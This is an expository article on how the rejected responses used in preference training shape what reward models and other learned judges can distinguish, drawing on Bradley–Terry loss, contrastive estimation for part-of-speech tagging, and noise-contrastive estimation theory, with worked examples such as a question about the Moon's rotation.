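# How the choice of negative examples shapes what reward models and other learned judges can tell apart

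## Comparison training and the part played by the rejected response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers to pick the best of several answers and to train the models that write the answers. The reward model learns to score from comparisons rather than from a written rule. People or other models look at two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better, and developers adjust the reward model until that response gets the higher number. The prompt and its two marked responses are called a preference pair, the better response is called the chosen one, and the worse is called the rejected one, or the negative. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the kind of loss used in this training contrastive, because it is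 computed by comparing examples rather than from each example alone. "Judge" is the wider term for any trained model that scores or compares responses, including reward models, verifiers that check solutions, and critics that write out objections.

A judge trained on comparisons learns from the difference between the better and worse responses, so the worse ones shape what it learns as much as the better ones do.

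### One question and three rejected answers

Take the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and a good answer: "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days, so the same side always faces us." A developer who needs a rejected answer to set against it might use any of these:

- An answer to another question: "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower there."
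- A clumsy answer: "Moon it turn one time and go round Earth one time in same 27 day about, so is always same side we are seeing."
- A fluent answer with one false fact: "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 hours, so the same side always faces us."

The boiling-water answer is true and well written, but a judge can reject it because it lacks the word "Moon". Since both answers in the pair are true, the pair holds no information about truth. The clumsy answer has the astronomy right, so it can teach a judge something about grammar but nothing about facts. The 27-hours answer matches the good one in topic, tone and length, and differs only in the unit of time. To rank this pair correctly for a reason that carries over to other pairs, a judge needs some knowledge of the Moon. However, if every false answer in the data swapped "days" for "hours",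 a judge could succeed just by marking down the word "hours". *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) creates rejected image captions in the same way, changing a red fence to a blue fence and leaving the rest of the caption as it was.

Measurements also show the weakness of negatives like the boiling-water answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained sentence encoders, which turn texts into vectors so that a program can compare them. Negatives from a different question helped, but clearly less than negatives from the same question. The paper's explanation is that topic alone is often enough to tell answers to different questions apart. Training with no negatives gave the worst results and left the encoders worse than they were before training.

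### From choices to scores

Comparison training includes worse answers to show which errors matter. Training by imitation raises the probability of text that people wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. In the Moon answer, replacing "circle" with "orbit" and replacing "days" with "hours" each change one word, but a person comparing the versions will accept the first change and reject the second.

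People also find it easier to compare responses than to score them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, so labelers picked the best of four responses instead. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers trained on every pair from each ranking, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. A response in the middle of a ranking is rejected in some pairs and chosen in others, so a negative is only worse than the response it is paired with and may still be a decent answer.

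The classical bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to infer the strength of sports teams from match results. Give the two responses the scores r₁ and r₂. The model then sets

P(first response preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, which is odds of about seven to one in favour of the first response. Training looks for scores under which the labelers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

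−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over all pairs. Some values show how it behaves:

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

A judge might be trained only on pairs that resemble the boiling-water one. If it gives the good Moon answer a 3 and the boiling-water answer a −2, its training loss is 0.007, and more pairs like this will barely change the judge. If it also gives the 27-hours answer a 3, it can only guess between that answer and the good one, which is the comparison that matters, and the developer cannot detect this from the training loss.

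A second consequence of the formula is that the loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every possible answer to the Moon question would leave the gaps, the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves this for any shift that depends on the prompt alone, because the shift appears in both scores and cancels in the subtraction. A score of 0.8 thus has "no stable meaning across prompts", as Li and colleagues put it. It may belong to an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. After training, the InstructGPT developers shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0. This shift is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't remove any offsets between prompts that arose in training.

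For the same reason, a judge cannot learn from a pair whether a response is acceptable. If both answers to the Moon question are false, a labeler still has to prefer one, and that answer enters the data as "chosen". *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes letting the labeler reject all the candidates. It treats that refusal as one more option in the choice model and measures scores relative to it, so a score above zero means the response is good enough for the prompt.

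### Shortcuts, and easy, hard and false negatives

A preference label does not include the reason for the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the label as a many-sided judgment reduced to a single comparison, from which a model may learn to prefer longer or more polite responses rather than better ones. In Zhao's medical example, a labeler compares two answers to a patient's question and chooses the more cautious one, which admits uncertainty, over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. Both "caveats matter" and "longer is better" explain this choice, and the loss does not distinguish between them. A shortcut is a feature that separates the training pairs but is not the quality the judge should measure.

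Stiennon and colleagues found that their own reward model used length as a shortcut. They had people make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether the model scored the improved version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

An easy negative can be rejected on superficial features alone. The boiling-water answer is easy because of its topic, and the clumsy answer because of its grammar. A hard negative, such as the 27-hours answer, resembles the chosen response so closely that only the intended difference separates them. That difference depends on what the judge is meant to assess. A judge of prose style would learn from the clumsy answer and nothing from the 27-hours answer. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), on the retrieval of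 evidence, defines hard negatives by their close similarity to positives. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test for judges of AI agents, adds the condition that verbosity and formatting should not give the negative away. One of its methods makes small edits to the visible text in a high-scoring record of an agent's work and leaves the recorded tool calls unchanged.

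A rejected response is a false negative if it is as good as the chosen one. Suppose a developer pairs the good Moon answer with this rejected response: "One spin takes the Moon as long as one orbit, roughly four weeks, so one side stays turned towards us." It is just as good, so the pair trains the judge to mark down a correct answer for its wording.

False negatives are a known risk of searching for hard negatives. *Beyond Topical Similarity* warns that when a retrieval system supplies the negatives, the documents it ranks highest may well be relevant but unlabeled. Careless random sampling also produces false negatives. One easy way to get negatives is to use the correct answers to other questions in the same training batch. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports that with exam questions, where the name of a drug or an organ recurs as an answer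 across thousands of items, the supposed negative is often another correct answer to a similar question. The developers had to mask repeated answers out of the comparison.

### What becomes of the scores

The language model whose responses a judge scores is called the policy. A developer can use a finished reward model either to rank the policy's responses or to train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Best-of-N is a ranking method in which the developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither use penalises a fault that leaves the score unchanged, so if a judge gives the 27-hours answer the same 3 as the correct one, neither will favour the correct answer.

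Training a policy strongly against a flawed reward model can make its outputs worse, as well as let existing faults through. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model, each more strongly than the last. Light training improved the summaries, according to human labelers. With stronger training, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until the summaries it predicted they would strongly prefer were ones they rarely preferred. The researchers point to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on. Their experiment did not vary the rejected summaries separately, so it cannot show whether those summaries contributed to the problem.

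Part of the difficulty is that the policy changes during training, so a reward model trained on the original model's responses soon has to score kinds of responses it wasn't trained on. On-policy responses come from the policy being trained, while off-policy responses come from a person or another model, which may be an earlier version of the policy. Ziegler and colleagues tried to fix this by continuing to collect comparisons from the changing policy and retraining the reward model on them. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's responses. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the extra collection made practically no difference. The source of the chosen and rejected responses changed together, so the 71% can't be attributed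 to the rejected responses alone.

### How much the rejected responses decide

A developer can take the rejected response from the same policy as the chosen one, from an earlier version of it, from a generator built to produce bad answers, or from human writers. Zhao writes that such choices "determine which distinctions the reward model can learn." He adds that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal but miss subtle differences in truthfulness, while if the two responses are too similar, the labels may become noisy and expensive.

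Labeling records support the second half of this claim. Ziegler and colleagues, who drew the responses in each comparison from a single policy, report considerable disagreement even among careful raters, especially over similar outputs. The researchers themselves agreed on the best of four responses about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The InstructGPT labelers, after screening and training, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But labels get noisy when responses are close in quality, and responses can be close in wording without being close in quality. The two Moon answers differ by only one word, yet the label is certain because whoever changed "days" to "hours" knows which version is false. The trade-off therefore matters much less when someone has made one response worse on purpose than when someone has to find out which is worse.

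The rejected responses used in training may not fully determine what a reward model can tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs that matched a summary with a version that reversed the participants' roles. The larger model preferred the original 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. The training comparisons used ordinary summaries by models and people, with no reversals deliberately added. Some reversals may have occurred naturally, but a reward model also starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of text, and it may have learned the distinction there.

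It is unclear how much the rejected responses in the training data determine what a judge can tell apart, and how much the judge's prior knowledge makes up for what the pairs leave out. The practical question is when easy negatives leave a judge unable to detect important errors, and when hard negatives cause other problems.

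## Contrastive estimation and negatives made by small changes to a sentence

The idea that negatives steer what a model learns is older than reward models for language. In *Contrastive Estimation*, Smith and Eisner (2005) wanted to train a model to label each word of a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using unlabeled text. The model had to learn from sentences people had written and altered versions of them.

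### Where the probability comes from

The probabilities a model assigns to all the sentences it allows sum to one, so when training makes the observed sentences more probable, others must become less probable. Ordinary training doesn't specify which ones. Smith and Eisner proposed specifying them by defining, for each observed sentence x, a neighbourhood N(x), which contains x and altered versions of it. The altered versions are the negatives, and training shifts probability from them to x.

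Training then looks for the weights θ that maximise

∏ᵢ p(X = xᵢ | X ∈ N(xᵢ), θ),

a product over the training sentences. Each factor answers a narrow question: supposing that somebody wrote one of the sentences in N(xᵢ), how probable is it that they wrote xᵢ?

The model is log-linear. It describes a sentence x with a possible labeling y by a list of feature counts f(x, y), for instance how often "delicate" carries the label adjective. Every feature has a weight, and the pair gets the score u(x, y) = exp(θ · f(x, y)). Nobody knows the right labeling, so the model adds up the scores of all of them. Call that sum S(x). The objective becomes a ratio of sums,

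∏ᵢ S(xᵢ) / Σ S(x′), with x′ running over N(xᵢ).

If a neighbourhood has six members with equal sums, the observed sentence has a probability of 1/6. If the observed sentence's sum is ten times that of each of the other five, its probability is 10/15, or 0.67. If the neighbourhood contains only the observed sentence x, with sum S(x), and one altered version x′, the probability of x is S(x) / (S(x) + S(x′)), which equals σ(log S(x) − log S(x′)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log S in place of the reward.

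Ordinary likelihood is the special case in which the neighbourhood is every possible sentence. The denominator is then a sum over infinitely many sentences, which is hard to compute and may not be finite. Contrastive estimation uses a small neighbourhood partly to avoid this difficulty and partly to improve accuracy. *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language* (Smith, 2006) gives the example of a training sentence that contains "coffee". When every possible sentence is a negative, a model can raise the likelihood of that sentence by making "coffee" more probable everywhere or by making "granola" less probable, though neither change has anything to do with grammar.

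An earlier scheme by Stefan Riezler used the other training sentences as the neighbourhood. Smith and Eisner grant that it was effective in some cases but call it misguided, because it raises the probability of each good sentence at the expense of all the other good ones. This objection applies only partly to reward models that use answers to other questions as negatives, because the prompt usually makes those answers wrong, whereas Riezler's sentences had no prompt.

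The gradient shows what a neighbourhood can teach. If L is the logarithm of the objective, then for the weight of feature j

∂L/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ ( E[fⱼ | xᵢ] − E[fⱼ | N(xᵢ)] ).

The first term is the feature's expected count in the observed sentence under the model, averaged over possible labelings. The second is its expected count across the whole neighbourhood, with each member weighted by its current probability. If the alterations leave a feature's expected count unchanged, the two terms cancel and the sentence doesn't change that feature's weight. A neighbour that already has a very low probability under the model contributes almost nothing, like the boiling-water answer in a trained judge.

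### The neighbours of one sentence

The table shows five neighbourhoods for Smith and Eisner's example, "natural language is a delicate thing". The sizes include the original sentence and are calculated assuming that no word occurs twice.

| Neighbourhood | Alteration | Size for m words | Size here | One member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEL1WORD | Delete one word | m + 1 | 7 | natural language is a thing |
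| TRANS1 | Swap two adjacent words | m | 6 | natural language a is delicate thing |
| DELORTRANS1 | Delete one word or swap two | 2m | 12 | any member of the two above |
| DEL1SUBSEQ | Delete one unbroken run of words, short of the whole sentence | m(m + 1)/2 | 21 | natural thing |
| LENGTH | Any words, same number of them | Vᵐ for a vocabulary of V words | 10²⁴ if V is 10,000 | granola is coffee a a watched |

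The choice of alterations rests on a view of why people write the sentences they do. A swap usually leaves the intended meaning recoverable, yet the writer did not choose the swapped version, presumably because it was less grammatical. Smith gives a formal version of this, which he credits to Dale Schuurmans. Split a sentence into its content c and its syntax s. If the alterations keep the content and vary only the syntax, the probability of the observed sentence within its neighbourhood is

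p(c, s) / Σ p(c, s′) = p(s | c), with the sum over s′.

Training this way rewards a model for predicting the syntax given the content, but not for predicting the content itself. More generally, the model learns mainly to predict what the alteration destroys, given what it preserves.

Real alterations are cruder than that. Smith examines each neighbour. Two of the six deletions, "language is a delicate thing" and "natural language is a thing", are good English. He calls three of the five swaps poor and two poetic, including "natural language is a thing delicate". The two good deletions are false negatives by the definition used for preference pairs.

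Smith and Eisner allowed for this, writing that neighbours "are not treated as hard negative examples", where "hard" means certain rather than closely resembling the original. Training only moves probability from the neighbours to the observed sentence. If a neighbour such as "language is a delicate thing" follows patterns that are common in the rest of the text, training on the other sentences raises its probability again. The method therefore needs neighbours that are worse than the original on average, but not in every case. Smith contrasts this with the classical theory of language learning, in which a negative example is always a string outside the language.

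### Tagging newspaper text without labels

For the main experiment, Smith and Eisner used between 12,000 and 96,000 words of unlabelled *Wall Street Journal* text and a dictionary that listed the possible labels of every word. Words in the text had an average of 2.3 possible labels. They compared training on their neighbourhoods with expectation-maximization (EM), the standard algorithm for maximising ordinary likelihood when part of the data is hidden.

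Each method had a smoothing setting that limits how extreme the weights become. Smith and Eisner chose it without any labels, by checking which setting gave the best value of the training objective on 5,000 further words. They also reported what an "oracle" would have chosen, meaning the setting with the highest accuracy according to the answer key. These are the results for 96,000 words, counting only words with more than one possible label:

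| Training | Accuracy, setting chosen without labels | Accuracy, oracle's setting |
|---|---|---|
| LENGTH | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| DELORTRANS1 | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| TRANS1 | 74.7% | 79.0% |
| EM | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| DEL1WORD | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| DEL1SUBSEQ | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Random choice | 35.1% | |

With the oracle's settings, the top three are within half a point of one another, so their order means little. They are far ahead of the rest. EM trained on more than 1.1 million words of text reached only 66.6%, or 70.0% with a better search procedure.

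Smith and Eisner argue that deletions did poorly because removing a word, or a short run of words, often does very little damage. Where it does some, a model can account for the difference without using anything like nouns and verbs. A model could also satisfy the objective just by measuring length, because every altered sentence in DEL1WORD is shorter than the original, and a model that gives every word a positive weight will always favour the original. Stiennon and colleagues later found the same shortcut in their reward model for summaries.

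Neither larger nor smaller neighbourhoods were consistently better. DEL1SUBSEQ, with 21 members for the example sentence, did 17 points worse than TRANS1, with six. It should have done better if small neighbourhoods worked only as easier-to-compute substitutes for the set of all sentences. But LENGTH, which is enormous, did best. Mixing uninformative negatives with informative ones did little harm. DELORTRANS1 contains every deletion in DEL1WORD, and its accuracy is close to that of swaps alone.

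The margin over EM needs more careful interpretation than the margin between swaps and deletions. LENGTH's objective is almost the same as ordinary likelihood, yet LENGTH beat EM by 18 points. Small changes to sentences cannot explain that gap, because LENGTH does not use them. The EM runs also differed in how they represented and smoothed the weights and how they searched for the best ones. By contrast, only the negatives differed between TRANS1 and DEL1WORD, and accuracy differed by about 15 points.

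### Taking the dictionary away

A second experiment considerably weakens the argument for easy negatives based on the high score of LENGTH, whose strings are nearly all word salad. Smith and Eisner took 24,000 words of text and cut down the dictionary so that rare words could carry any label. To compensate, they gave the models spelling features: word endings of up to three letters, an initial capital, a hyphen or a digit. A word ending in "-ly", for example, is probably an adverb. They also reduced the 45 labels to 17 and scored all words, which makes these figures higher than the earlier ones. The table shows accuracy with the oracle's setting.

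| Words with dictionary entries | Possible labels per word | DELORTRANS1 with spelling | TRANS1 with spelling | LENGTH with spelling | EM, no spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 91.9% | 84.4% |
| Those in the first 500 sentences | 3.7 | 90.8% | 90.1% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| Those that occur at least twice | 4.4 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 73.8% | 70.9% |
| Those that occur at least three times | 5.5 | 89.8% | 89.5% | 73.6% | 66.5% |

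With the full dictionary, LENGTH was slightly ahead. With the thinnest dictionary, it lost 18 points, while the two neighbourhoods with swaps, DELORTRANS1 and TRANS1, lost less than two. Spelling features accounted for most of that difference. With the thinnest dictionary, they added 12.6 points to DELORTRANS1 and 16.1 to TRANS1, but only 1.3 to LENGTH.

The gradient explains this. In LENGTH, "delicate" appears in the observed sentence but in only a small fraction of its neighbours, so training raises the weights for "delicate". The model improves its objective by learning which words newspapers use, even with labels that make no grammatical sense. In TRANS1, every neighbour contains "delicate" exactly once, so the word's expected count, summed over all its possible labels, is the same in both terms of the gradient and cancels. Training can only shift weight for "delicate" from one label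 to another, and the model can tell the observed order from the swapped ones only through the sequence of labels, which is what a tagger needs to learn.

Smith and Eisner checked this explanation against labeled data. For each label, they compared the words the trained models associated with it to the words that have that label in the data. LENGTH's associations were more accurate than TRANS1's over the ten most common labels, which cover 95.6% of the text. LENGTH had learned something correct about the vocabulary, but it was of little use for the task. This weakness was barely noticeable with a complete dictionary, because the dictionary already excluded most of the wrong labels.

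The oracle's settings make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. When the researchers chose the settings without labels, DELORTRANS1 still beat LENGTH in the bottom row, 78.3% to 73.2%, but by five points instead of sixteen.

### Learning grammar from altered sentences

Smith's thesis applies the method to a harder problem, finding which word each word depends on (its parent). In the example sentence, "delicate" depends on "thing". He trained a model on English newspaper sentences of at most ten words, reduced to their part-of-speech labels, and measured the percentage of words it attached to the right parent. A fixed rule that learns nothing from the text scores 39.5%.

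Here deletions helped when combined with swaps. From one set of starting weights, deletions alone gave 38.3%, swaps alone 28.9%, and the two together 57.6%. EM gave 22.8% from the same weights and 41.7% from its best starting weights. A plausible reason for the combination's advantage is that deleting a word tends to leave another word without a partner it requires, while a swap breaks the word order, and a grammar has to account for both. The combination also led by about nine points from a second set of starting weights, but from a third, with all weights at zero, swaps alone did better than the combination (39.6% against 35.8%).

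This dependence on the starting weights is a weakness of the method. Because the structure is hidden, the objective has many local maxima, and training stops at whichever one is near. When Smith trained models with the combined neighbourhood from 100 random starting points, they finished with nearly the same value of the training objective but very different accuracies. From random starting points, the method typically improved a model less than EM did, and it had an advantage only when the starting point was carefully chosen. Reaching 57.6% also required some labeled sentences to pick the best of several finished models, although five worked as well as 500. When Smith picked by the training objective alone, accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 41.6% for EM under the same conditions.

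Smith notes that contrastive estimation does not give the best results in his thesis, where the highest English accuracy is 66.7%. He attributes this to a lack of inventiveness in designing neighbourhoods rather than to a flaw in the method.

### Graded, targeted and realistic alterations

Smith also suggested two improvements that later work took up in some form. One was to treat some neighbours as worse than others. Gimpel and Bansal (2014), in *Weakly-Supervised Learning with Cost-Augmented Contrastive Estimation*, did this by adding a cost to the score of each altered sentence during training. The simplest version of the cost counts the adjacent word pairs in the altered sentence that the original lacks. A higher cost raises the neighbour's score, so training penalises that neighbour more. They tested the approach on five languages, without a tagging dictionary, and it improved on plain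 contrastive estimation. Their full method also includes preferences about label sequences, so the overall gain does not show how much the graded negatives contributed.

Smith also suggested building the neighbourhood around a task. For a spelling corrector, the neighbours of a clean sentence could be misspelled versions of it. For an existing system, they could be the mistakes the system actually makes, and a model would be trained to separate them from correct output. In reward modelling, these mistakes would be called on-policy negatives.

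Rasooli and Parthasarathy (2018), working at Microsoft, came close to this second idea in *Entity-Aware Language Model as an Unsupervised Reranker*. When someone asks a voice assistant to play a song, the speech recogniser proposes several transcriptions and a second program, the reranker, picks one. The reranker is a judge, and with five transcriptions per request it performs Best-of-5. Training it normally requires recordings with hand-made transcripts. Rasooli and Parthasarathy used only written requests and made the wrong transcriptions themselves by replacing random words with similar-sounding ones. For example, they turned a request beginning "jim dandy's near me" into a negative beginning "gym dandies near me".

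They filtered the negatives twice, because real recognition errors are mostly fluent and many random replacements are not. From 30 altered versions of each request, they kept the five with the highest probability under a simple language model. Then they trained on only the million requests, out of 5.2 million, that had the most fluent negatives. Noise-contrastive estimation, a related method, would have required the probability of each negative, which they could not easily calculate because they changed several words at once.

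On test recordings, the recogniser alone got 12.52% of words wrong. Reranking with a standard neural language model reduced this to 11.56%, the new reranker to 11.35%, and the two together to 11.12%. Always choosing the best of the five transcriptions would have given 7.32%, so the combination achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement. It is unknown how much of that improvement came from the negatives, because the reranker also had access to a database of 13 million song entries and the experiment did not include a version trained on other negatives.

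### From hidden labels to scores

A neighbourhood of two gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so the algebra of contrastive estimation applies directly to judges. Anything the two texts share drops out of the comparison, such as the word counts in TRANS1 or the prompt's own contribution to the score in a preference pair. Li and colleagues construct neighbours in this sense when they change one colour word in a caption. The LENGTH result also has a counterpart in the judge trained only on pairs like the boiling-water one. A test may not reveal what such a judge lacks if other information in the task makes up for the gap, as with the full dictionary.

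The accuracy figures transfer less well to learned judges. Smith and Eisner used the scores only to learn the hidden labels, whereas a judge's scores are its output. A model could learn excellent labels and still be mediocre at telling good sentences from damaged ones.

In a test closer to a judge's task, Smith's thesis measured how well grammar models trained on one neighbourhood picked out the original sentence in another. The score is the log probability the model gave to the original, so values nearer zero are better. Each model clearly outperformed the other on the kind of change it was trained on. On deletions, the deletion-trained model scored −1.38 and the swap-trained model −2.61; on swaps, they scored −4.05 and −1.93. A model trained on both kinds came close to the better score each time, with −1.39 on deletions and −2.24 on swaps. These were small models that read only part-of-speech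 labels and started with almost no knowledge of the language. A reward model starts with far more knowledge, so it may not show gaps this large.

The labels also have a different origin, because no person compared a sentence with its neighbours. Instead, what somebody wrote was assumed to be better than any altered version of it. This assumption is nearly always right when the words "is a" are swapped, but it often fails when an adjective is deleted. Contrastive estimation can tolerate scattered failures because other sentences correct them, but neither it nor a learned judge has that protection when a whole class of alterations is harmless. If a developer's editing procedure regularly produces paraphrases and marks them all as worse, no other pair in the data corrects the error, and the judge learns to penalise paraphrase.

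## Theory of what a judge learns from its negatives

A judge's scores would depend on where the rejected responses came from even if it could give any score to any response and train on unlimited pairs. Statisticians had worked out how before anyone trained reward models for language. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) fits probability models whose formulas give the right proportions but don't sum to one. Rescaling them to sum to one would require an infeasible sum over every possible outcome. Smith and Eisner had avoided this by summing over a small neighbourhood instead, while *Noise-contrastive estimation* trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise.

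### Telling data from noise

Mix equal numbers of real examples, which occur with probability p(u), and noise examples, which occur with probability q(u). Among all the copies of u in the mixture, the share that is real is p(u) / (p(u) + q(u)). The best possible classifier outputs exactly this share, and its log odds are

log p(u) − log q(u).

If a sentence is four times as common in the data as in the noise, 80% of its copies are real, and the log odds are log 4, or 1.39 (all logarithms here are natural). Because the statistician chose the noise, they can calculate log q(u) and add it to the log odds to get the target, log p(u).

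Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012) proves that with unlimited data the method recovers the data distribution p, provided that noise can occur wherever data can. If instead all the data are positive numbers and all the noise is negative, the classifier can separate them perfectly without learning anything about how the positive numbers are distributed.

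Reward model training differs from this in that developers don't add log q back. Often they can't, because their rejected responses come from a mixture of models and edits, and they have no formula for the probability of those responses. The judge's score therefore remains a ratio that depends on the sampler.

For noise-contrastive estimation, Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data. For normalized models, even noise with the same distribution as the data works well. The variance of the estimate is then twice that of maximum likelihood when there is as much noise as data, and 1.1 times when there is ten times as much noise. But if a judge's rejected responses have the same distribution as its chosen ones, the density ratio between them is one everywhere and the judge learns nothing. Its negatives should therefore resemble the positives in everything except the quality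 it is meant to measure.

### The ranking form

A judge scores a response to a particular prompt, so it needs a version of the method for conditional probabilities. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared two. In the classification version, the model labels each response as real or noise. In the ranking version, it picks the real response y₀ out of a line-up with K negatives from the sampler, and the loss is

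The loss is −log [ exp(s̄(x, y₀)) / Σ exp(s̄(x, yₖ)) ], where s̄(x, y) = s(x, y) − log q(y) and k runs from 0 to K.

With a single negative this is −log σ(s̄(x, y₀) − s̄(x, y₁)), the Bradley–Terry loss.

The classification version recovers the right probabilities only if the exponentiated scores add up to the same total for every prompt. The ranking version doesn't need this, because anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking version recovers the right probabilities with any number of negatives, even one. More negatives make the estimate more precise but don't change the quantity being estimated.

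The term −log q(y) inside the loss removes the sampler's effect from the learned score. Reward-model training omits this term, so the reward takes the place of s̄ and tends towards log p(y | x) − log q(y), plus an offset that depends only on the prompt.

The result is easiest to interpret when the negatives are answers to other prompts. Then q(y) is how common a response is overall, and the ratio measures how much more often it follows this prompt than prompts in general. Statisticians call this pointwise mutual information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train text reward models this way in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut web documents in two and treat the true continuation as chosen and the other continuations in the batch as rejected.

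### Deriving the density ratio

Li and colleagues state the corresponding result for their loss as Proposition 1. They compare every chosen response in a batch of eight pairs with every rejected one, giving 64 comparisons, most of them between responses to different images.

Let a and b each stand for a prompt (including any image) together with a response. P(a) is the frequency of a among the chosen examples, and Q(a) is its frequency among the rejected ones. When the chosen and rejected examples in a comparison come from different entries in the batch, they are independent, so "a chosen, b rejected" occurs in training with frequency P(a)Q(b), and "b chosen, a rejected" with frequency P(b)Q(a).

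Let δ = s(a) − s(b) be the score gap, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the loss. The two kinds of encounter together contribute

P(a)Q(b) ℓ(βδ) + P(b)Q(a) ℓ(−βδ),

where β is a fixed scaling constant. The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(βδ) = P(a)Q(b) / (P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a)).

In words, the judge's stated probability that a is better should equal the share of their encounters in which a was the chosen one. Taking log odds of both sides,

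βδ = log [P(a)/Q(a)] − log [P(b)/Q(b)].

The right-hand side is one quantity evaluated at a, minus the same quantity evaluated at b. A judge that uses this quantity as its score therefore satisfies the condition for all pairs at once. Prompts are equally frequent on the chosen and rejected sides, so their frequencies cancel, leaving

s*(x, y) = (1/β) log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + C.

There is one constant C, rather than one for each prompt, because this loss also compares responses across prompts.

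The formula has no term for quality, so any property more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it to. An invented dataset shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose that length and truth are independent within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones, and that β is 1.

| Property | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Contribution to score |
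|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | +1.39 |
| Short | 20% | 80% | −1.39 |
| True | 90% | 60% | +0.41 |
| False | 10% | 40% | −1.39 |

The judge scores a long false answer 0 and a short true answer −0.98, so it ranks the false one higher. More data from the same sources would only strengthen that preference.

If long responses were equally common among the chosen and rejected responses, length would not affect the score in this example, but matching overall lengths isn't always enough. Li and colleagues give a case with two lengths and two kinds of content. Half of the chosen and half of the rejected responses are long. For one kind of content, though, the long version is four times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected, and for the other kind the ratio is reversed, so length still affects the score. To remove its effect, a developer has to match lengths separately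 for each kind of content.

They also use a simple model to show that negatives taken from other prompts don't teach a judge about correctness. Each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and a fraction η of responses is correct on every topic. If the negatives are responses to other prompts, the chosen and rejected responses are correct equally often, so the ideal judge gives correct and incorrect answers on a topic the same score. If each negative is instead a copy of the chosen response edited to switch correct to incorrect, or the reverse, the ideal judge scores a correct answer log(η / (1 − η)) higher than an incorrect one. This gap is 2.20 if 90% of the chosen responses are correct and 0.41 if 60% are. The edits teach the judge to score correct answers higher as long as more than half of the chosen responses are correct.

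### Where the proposition stops applying

Proposition 1 does not cover human-labeled pairs. When a person decides which of two responses is better, the chosen and rejected responses are not independent, and Li and colleagues note that their separate distributions then don't determine the objective. The same algebra gives a different minimum, σ(βδ) = π, where π is the share of labelers who prefer a to b. The frequency of the pair doesn't affect this minimum because it multiplies both terms of the loss and cancels. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, an unrestricted judge with unlimited data would recover their preferences from any sampler whose comparisons connect all the responses.

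This limits the claim that the sampler determines the reward. When a procedure supplies the negatives, for example as edits or other people's answers, the sampler changes the target itself. When people label the pairs, the sampler matters because data are finite, some comparisons never occur, and a real judge cannot represent every possible scoring rule.

Li and colleagues point out that the proposition doesn't fully describe the judge they trained either. It assumes that positives and negatives come from the same set of possible responses. Their sampler sometimes uses another image's caption as a negative, and that caption would never be a true caption of the image being judged. The ratio for such a caption is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap, and no finite optimum exists.

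The proposition also assumes that the two captions in a comparison are independent, but in eight of the 64 comparisons the rejected caption is an edit of the other. These eight make up 12.5% of the loss and shift its optimum. In one example, two responses occur among the positives 80% and 20% of the time, and an edit always turns one into the other. The formula gives a gap of log 16, or 2.77, while the full loss gives log 11, or 2.40, so the order is the same but the formula's ratio is no longer exact.

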